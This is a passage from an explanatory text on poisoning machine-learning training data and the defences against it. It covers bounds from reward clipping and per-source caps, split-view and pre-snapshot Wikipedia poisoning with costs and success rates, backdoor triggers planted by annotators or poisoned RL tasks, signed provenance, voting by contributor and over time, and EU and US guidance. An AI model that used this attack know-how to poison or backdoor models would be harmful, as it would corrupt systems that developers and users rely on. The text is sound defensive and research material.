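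By the same calculation as in the earlier cheetah example, a multiplier of −1 lowers the average reward only to 0.98 times its true value. The filtered method learned well at every attack size, and its filter detected the corrupted runs more reliably as the false rewards grew. Clipping and filtering therefore complement each other here, since small false rewards do little damage and large ones are easier to find. But this was a simple attack that affected only 1 per cent of the runs, and the attacker didn't try to evade the filter.

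### How a clip and a cap make a bound

Clipping limits the size of each false reward but not how many there are. A cap on how many points each source can contribute limits the number, provided that the attacker controls only a few sources. Suppose there are 10,000 runs, each with a total reward between 0 and 1, and that no source can supply more than 20 runs and the attacker controls at most five sources. The attacker can then corrupt at most 100 runs, or 1 per cent, and change the average reward by at most 0.01. This limit holds whatever false values the attacker chooses, even if the defender can't identify them.

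The bound holds only if rewards are clipped and the number of runs an attacker can supply is capped. Otherwise, a single run with a reward of a million could change the average by 100, or the attacker could supply most of the runs.

The same reasoning applies to gradients if the developer clips each run's gradient separately. With a maximum length of 1, replacing a gradient can change it by at most 2, which happens when a full-length gradient is reversed. Replacing 100 of the 10,000 gradients can therefore move their average by at most 0.02. This limit covers only one update, and later updates start from parameters the attacker has already influenced. A guarantee for the final policy also has to limit how these effects build up.

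The paper that introduced the filtered method proves such a guarantee for natural policy gradient, the algorithm on which TRPO is based. The attacker it considers watches training and can change rewards and next states at any point, in up to a fraction ε of the runs. If the false rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected loss from poisoning is of order √ε, and the algorithm doesn't need to know ε. At 1 per cent contamination, √ε is 0.1, compared with 0.32 for the ε^(1/4) in the filtered method's guarantee, which allows false rewards of any size. No algorithm can guarantee a loss of smaller order than ε.

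The other factors can be very large, however. For an environment small enough to list in a table, the bound is

√(Aκε / (1 − γ)⁵)

ignoring constants and logarithms, where A is the number of actions, γ is the discount and κ measures how well the starting states cover the situations that the best policy meets. With four actions, a discount of 0.9 and a κ of 1, the bound at 1 per cent contamination is about 63, although the total reward can't exceed 10. It falls below 10 only if ε is less than 0.025 per cent. The theorem shows that limits on size and share are enough to control the damage in principle, but it doesn't give a developer a useful figure at 1 per cent.

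Limiting how many records each source can add to the whole dataset also doesn't protect rare actions. With a cap of 20 records per source, one dishonest source could supply all 20 records of the storeroom in the earlier example. If each source could supply only one record for any given state and action, an attacker with five sources could control at most five of the 20. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the attacker could then change the average reward by at most 0.25. But a robot that discovered the storeroom by itself would also count only once, so the system would learn the parcel's value more slowly, until other robots had made the same trip.

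## Securing the sources of training data

A cap on records per source works only if the developer knows where each record came from. Knowing this also helps with points that no filter can recognise from their content, such as a false label that a careless but honest annotator might have given. The developer can check who supplied the point, when, and whether anyone has changed it since.

### Web content that changes after someone lists it

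Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions. The compilers don't distribute the images because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, so each developer downloads them later. The list stays the same, but whoever controls an address can change the image there at any time. If the owner lets the domain name expire, anyone can buy it and replace the images. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this attack split-view poisoning, because the developer receives something different from what the compiler saw.

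They found that, for $60 a year or less, an attacker could control at least 0.01 per cent of each dataset they priced. The table shows how much of five of these datasets an attacker could control for $1,000.

| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Share for sale for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.1 million | 4.51% | At least 0.61% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | At least 0.17% |
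| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | At least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | At least 0.10% |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | 2023 | 276 million | 0.24% | At least 0.02% |

Older lists tend to have a larger share of their images on domains that are for sale, but an attacker can buy control of more images in newer lists because those lists are much bigger. The total is about 750,000 images for COYO-700M, compared with about 600 for FaceScrub. COYO-700M was already this exposed on the day of its release, because collecting it took nearly a year and some of the domains expired during that time.

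To see whether such small shares matter, Carlini and colleagues trained a model on LAION-400M after replacing 1,000 images in their own copy, or 0.00025 per cent. They left the captions alone because an attacker who buys a domain can't change them. The attack made the model mislabel a chosen picture 60 per cent of the time. In a second test, the attack made an image filter classify a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90 per cent of the time. For $60, an attacker could have controlled about 40 times as many images, although not all would have had useful captions.

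The researchers also bought some of the expired domains, served no images from them, and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They looked for signs of a past attack in two of the datasets and found none.

The dataset's compiler can publish a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code computed from the file. Nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same code. The developer recomputes the hash after downloading the image and discards the image if the hashes don't match. This stops split-view poisoning, provided that the compiler computed the hash before the attacker took over the image's address.

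Checking each downloaded image against a cryptographic hash of the original detects tampering, but it also discards images that someone has only resized or recompressed. Of the 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched the original files. A perceptual hash, which ignores small changes, would keep more of them, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match the original's hash.

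By May 2024, six of the datasets, including LAION-400M, had published hashes. Carlini and colleagues had also added an optional hash check to the program behind about three quarters of the download traffic they saw. Three datasets released after the first version of their paper, including Falcon RefinedWeb, still had no hashes. Publishing hashes is useless if nobody checks them. FaceScrub and another collection of faces already had hashes, but for each dataset only one of the six most popular download scripts verified them.

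### Edits just before a snapshot

Wikipedia's editors usually remove vandalism within minutes, but developers train on copies of the site that Wikipedia publishes twice a month. An attacker who can predict when the copying program will reach an article can insert false text shortly beforehand, and that text stays in the copy after editors remove it from the site.

Carlini and colleagues estimated from records of past edits that an attacker could get false text into 6.5 per cent of English articles this way. For other languages the estimates ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 per cent, with a median of 8.2. They made no edits themselves, and they expect that bans and limits on editing would keep a real attacker well below these figures.

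One defence is to copy the articles in random order over a longer period. Editors of the English site take 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism, so if the copying takes 24 hours, an edit made at a random time has about a 10 per cent chance of getting into the copy. Another is to hold the copy back for a day and apply any corrections trusted editors make in the meantime. The researchers estimate that this would catch 90 per cent of malicious edits, compared with 50 per cent for a delay of five minutes. Neither method catches an edit that looks correct to the editors. Wikimedia, which runs the site, acknowledged the vulnerability, but the paper doesn't report any change to the copying procedure.

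Neither remedy works for a general crawl of the web such as Common Crawl, which has no trusted original to hash and no editors. Carlini and colleagues suggest accepting an image and caption only if the same pair appears on many sites. An attacker would then have to control many sites, but the developer would lose legitimate pairs that appear on only a few.

### Signed records of origin

A digital signature can show both that a file hasn't changed and who supplied it, while a hash can show only the first. The supplier computes the signature from the file with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key approved exactly that file.

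The US National Security Agency's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with CISA (the US cybersecurity agency), the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends a full system of such records. The supplier signs the original data, and anyone who later revises it signs the revision. The same applies to data for fine-tuning and for training from human feedback. The developer keeps the records in a database that accepts new entries but never overwrites old ones, verifies the database's certificate before each training run, and aborts the run if the check fails.

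Suppose a database stores signed labels and keeps a record of every change. If an annotator flips 200 stored labels, the developer can see who changed them and restore the originals. But if the annotator gave 200 false labels in the first place, their signatures are valid and don't reveal the fraud. Once someone discovers it, the developer can use the records to find everything else that annotator supplied, delete it and retrain.

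### Annotators and suppliers of environments

Access rules can limit an attacker's options. In Rando and Tramèr's attack, the annotator both wrote the prompts and labelled the responses, so they could include a trigger. If the developer's own staff write the prompts and assign them at random, an annotator cannot add a trigger or choose which comparisons to falsify.

The developer can also have three people label each comparison and take the majority label. If 5 per cent of annotators work for the attacker, they will form a majority on only 0.7 per cent of comparisons. This triples the cost of labelling, and it helps much less against a larger group. If 30 per cent of annotators work for the attacker, they will form a majority on 22 per cent of comparisons.

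A company that supplies environments for reinforcement learning may control the tasks, the simulated surroundings and the program that calculates the reward. The developer can record a hash of the environment it reviewed, so that the supplier can't replace it unnoticed, and can run the reward program on its own computers. The tasks could still be poisoned, and Guo and colleagues needed only 200 poisoned tasks for their backdoor. If the developer accepted at most 50 tasks from each supplier, an attacker would need four suppliers to deliver 200.

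Caps also make it more expensive to attack a dataset by buying expired domains. If a domain costs $10 a year and hosts 1,000 of the listed images, an attacker can control all of them for $10. With a cap of ten images per domain, the attacker has to buy 100 domains for $1,000 to control the same number of images. If accounts are free, one person can get around a cap per account by opening a hundred of them, so the developer also has to make accounts harder to open, for example by requiring proof of identity.

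### One contributor, one vote

Partition voting trains separate models on separate parts of the data, usually assigning each point to a part by hashing its content. If there are 250 models and one contributor owns 5,000 points, each model receives about 20 of those points, and the chance that at least one model receives none is about one in two million. The contributor can therefore influence every vote, and a certificate based on counting votes cannot rule out that they changed the result.

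If the developer instead hashes the contributor's account name, all 5,000 points go to the same model and the contributor can change only one vote. In the earlier example, where the models voted 160 to 90, the result would withstand 34 dishonest contributors, even if they supplied 170,000 points between them. Rewriting old points would also affect no more votes than adding new ones, whereas when the developer hashes by content, a rewritten point can move to a different part and affect two votes.

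This protection makes the parts uneven. If the dataset has a million points, each model trains on about 4,000 on average, but the model that receives the large contributor's 5,000 points trains on about 9,000, more than half of them from one account. A cap of 400 points per contributor would reduce that share to about 9 per cent, but it would discard 4,600 useful points if the contributor is honest.

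Splitting the data by contributor also limits an honest contributor to influencing one model's vote. Suppose an honest contributor's 5,000 points are the only Welsh messages in a spam filter's training set. If the developer splits the data by message, all 250 models train on a little Welsh, but if the developer splits it by contributor, only one model trains on any Welsh, and the other 249 can outvote it.

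### Limits on when an attacker was present

An attacker who can open accounts freely is not limited to a fixed number of points or contributors. In *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, Wang and Feizi (2023) propose measuring the attack by its earliness and duration instead. Earliness is how long before the end of data collection the attacker began, and duration is the time from the first poisoned point to the last. Both include the first and last periods, so an attack that begins in March and ends in May has a duration of three months. The attacker may add or remove any number of points within that time.

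This works only if an attacker can't give a new point an old date, though the attacker can still delay an honest point by blocking it and submitting it later. Lists of web addresses can break this condition. If the dataset dates an image by when a compiler listed it, not by when the developer downloaded it, an attacker who buys the domain can supply a new image under an old date. Checking the image against a hash recorded at listing would prevent this.

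Temporal aggregation is a defence that trains a new model in each period on the data from the last n periods. The k most recent models then vote on each prediction. Suppose 24 monthly models vote, each trained on a single month of data, and an attack began eight months ago. The attack can have affected only the eight newest models. If the 16 older models vote 14 to 2 for an answer, it wins by at least 14 to 10, even if all eight newer models vote against it. If the older models vote 11 to 5, the attacker might be able to reverse the result.

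If a new model is trained each period on the latest n periods of data, an attack that lasts τ periods can affect at most τ + n − 1 models. Out of 24 monthly models, six months of poisoning can affect six if each learns from one month of data, but 17 if each learns from twelve.

Wang and Feizi tested the method on 191,939 headlines from the news site HuffPost, published between February 2012 and December 2017. Models trained only on headlines from earlier months assigned each headline to one of 41 categories. The test set was the 91,329 headlines from the last 35 months. A single model trained on the latest month was right 54.09 per cent of the time. When 24 one-month models voted, accuracy fell only slightly. For what Wang and Feizi call a sizable share of the headlines, the vote was correct and provably withstood attacks that began up to 8–11 months earlier or lasted up to 6–9 months.

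Using a short training period as a defence suits subjects that change quickly. For world news, a model trained on the latest month was right 59 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for one trained on the last twelve months, so the shorter period improved both accuracy and security. For travel, the longer period raised accuracy from 52 to 62 per cent, so a developer would have to give up some accuracy or some security.

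The certificates don't cover an attacker who has been present for two years. They also don't cover poison in the pretrained language model that converted the headlines into numbers for all 24 classifiers, since that could affect every vote. In online reinforcement learning, the effects of an attack can outlast the attacker. If a month of false rewards teaches a robot to avoid the storeroom, its honest records from the following months will contain no visits there. Models trained on those months count as clean, but they still have no evidence of the storeroom's true rewards.

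### Official requirements and guidance

The EU's AI Act requires protection against poisoning for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Under paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 15* text, technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on training data or pretrained components. The measures must suit the circumstances and the risks.

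These duties don't apply yet. Those for stand-alone systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, the Act's general application date, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the new starting dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

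Article 15 doesn't specify how much poisoning a system has to withstand. It requires providers to declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but not a poison budget. It also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness, which could eventually include a poison budget.

The joint guidance from May 2025 is much more specific about methods but has no legal force of its own. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommends it to defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, among others. Besides signed records, the guidance advises compilers to publish hashes, developers to check them, and buyers to consider requiring suppliers to certify that their data contains no known compromised material. It advises organisations that can't examine web-crawled data properly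 to avoid using it for now. It sets no numerical limit either, and describes filtering at web scale as "a best-effort endeavor".

Some of its advice is weaker than it sounds. It recommends adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples, but Souly and colleagues found that more than 20 times as much clean text didn't clearly protect a model from 250 poisoned documents. It also recommends having several models vote, because the poison may affect only some of them, but doesn't tell developers to train the models on separate data. If they share a dataset, the same poison reaches all of them. It suggests that sudden changes in a system's behaviour are more likely to indicate an attack than gradual ones, but a patient attacker can make gradual changes.

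*Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), is the least demanding of the three documents. It defines common terms for attacks and defences and describes the limits of widely used defences, but following it is voluntary. It doesn't recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on the application. A developer could therefore follow all three documents without proving a bound on the damage from even one poisoned point.

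### Compromised sources and data written by models

Checks on origin can fail when an attacker takes over a trusted source. If a supplier's key is stolen, the attacker's data will have a valid signature. If someone poisons an image before the dataset's compiler computes its hash, the poisoned version will match the hash. Carlini and colleagues assume that compilers are honest in their own defences, and propose public logs of the hashes so that a compromised compiler can't secretly give different data to different developers. Such logs wouldn't reveal poison that every developer receives.

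This is a strong objection to accepting everything from approved sources, but a weaker one to limiting each source's influence. In the vote split by contributor, the certificate covers 34 accounts controlled by an attacker, whether created or stolen. The limit is less useful when a few suppliers provide most of the data. With five suppliers and one model for each, even a unanimous vote withstands only two compromised suppliers, and each model learns from only a fifth of the data.

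Data written by models is harder to secure. A signature can prove which model wrote a text, but through subliminal learning, even harmless-looking text can transmit that model's traits to models trained on it. The joint guidance advises developers to track the data behind each model they build on. It also recommends that suppliers of models certify that their training data contained no known compromised data, but this certification can't rule out poison that nobody has found.

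Synthetic data can also undo the protection gained by splitting the data by contributor. Suppose a developer trains a teacher model on the whole dataset of a million points and uses it to write extra examples for all 250 parts. The contributor with 5,000 points can then influence the teacher, and through it every model's vote. To keep the certificate valid, the developer could train a separate teacher on each part, but each would learn from only about 4,000 points. Alternatively, the developer could treat the shared teacher as one more contributor and give all of its text to a single model. This works only if the teacher's output is a small part of the data, because otherwise the other 249 models have too little data to learn from.
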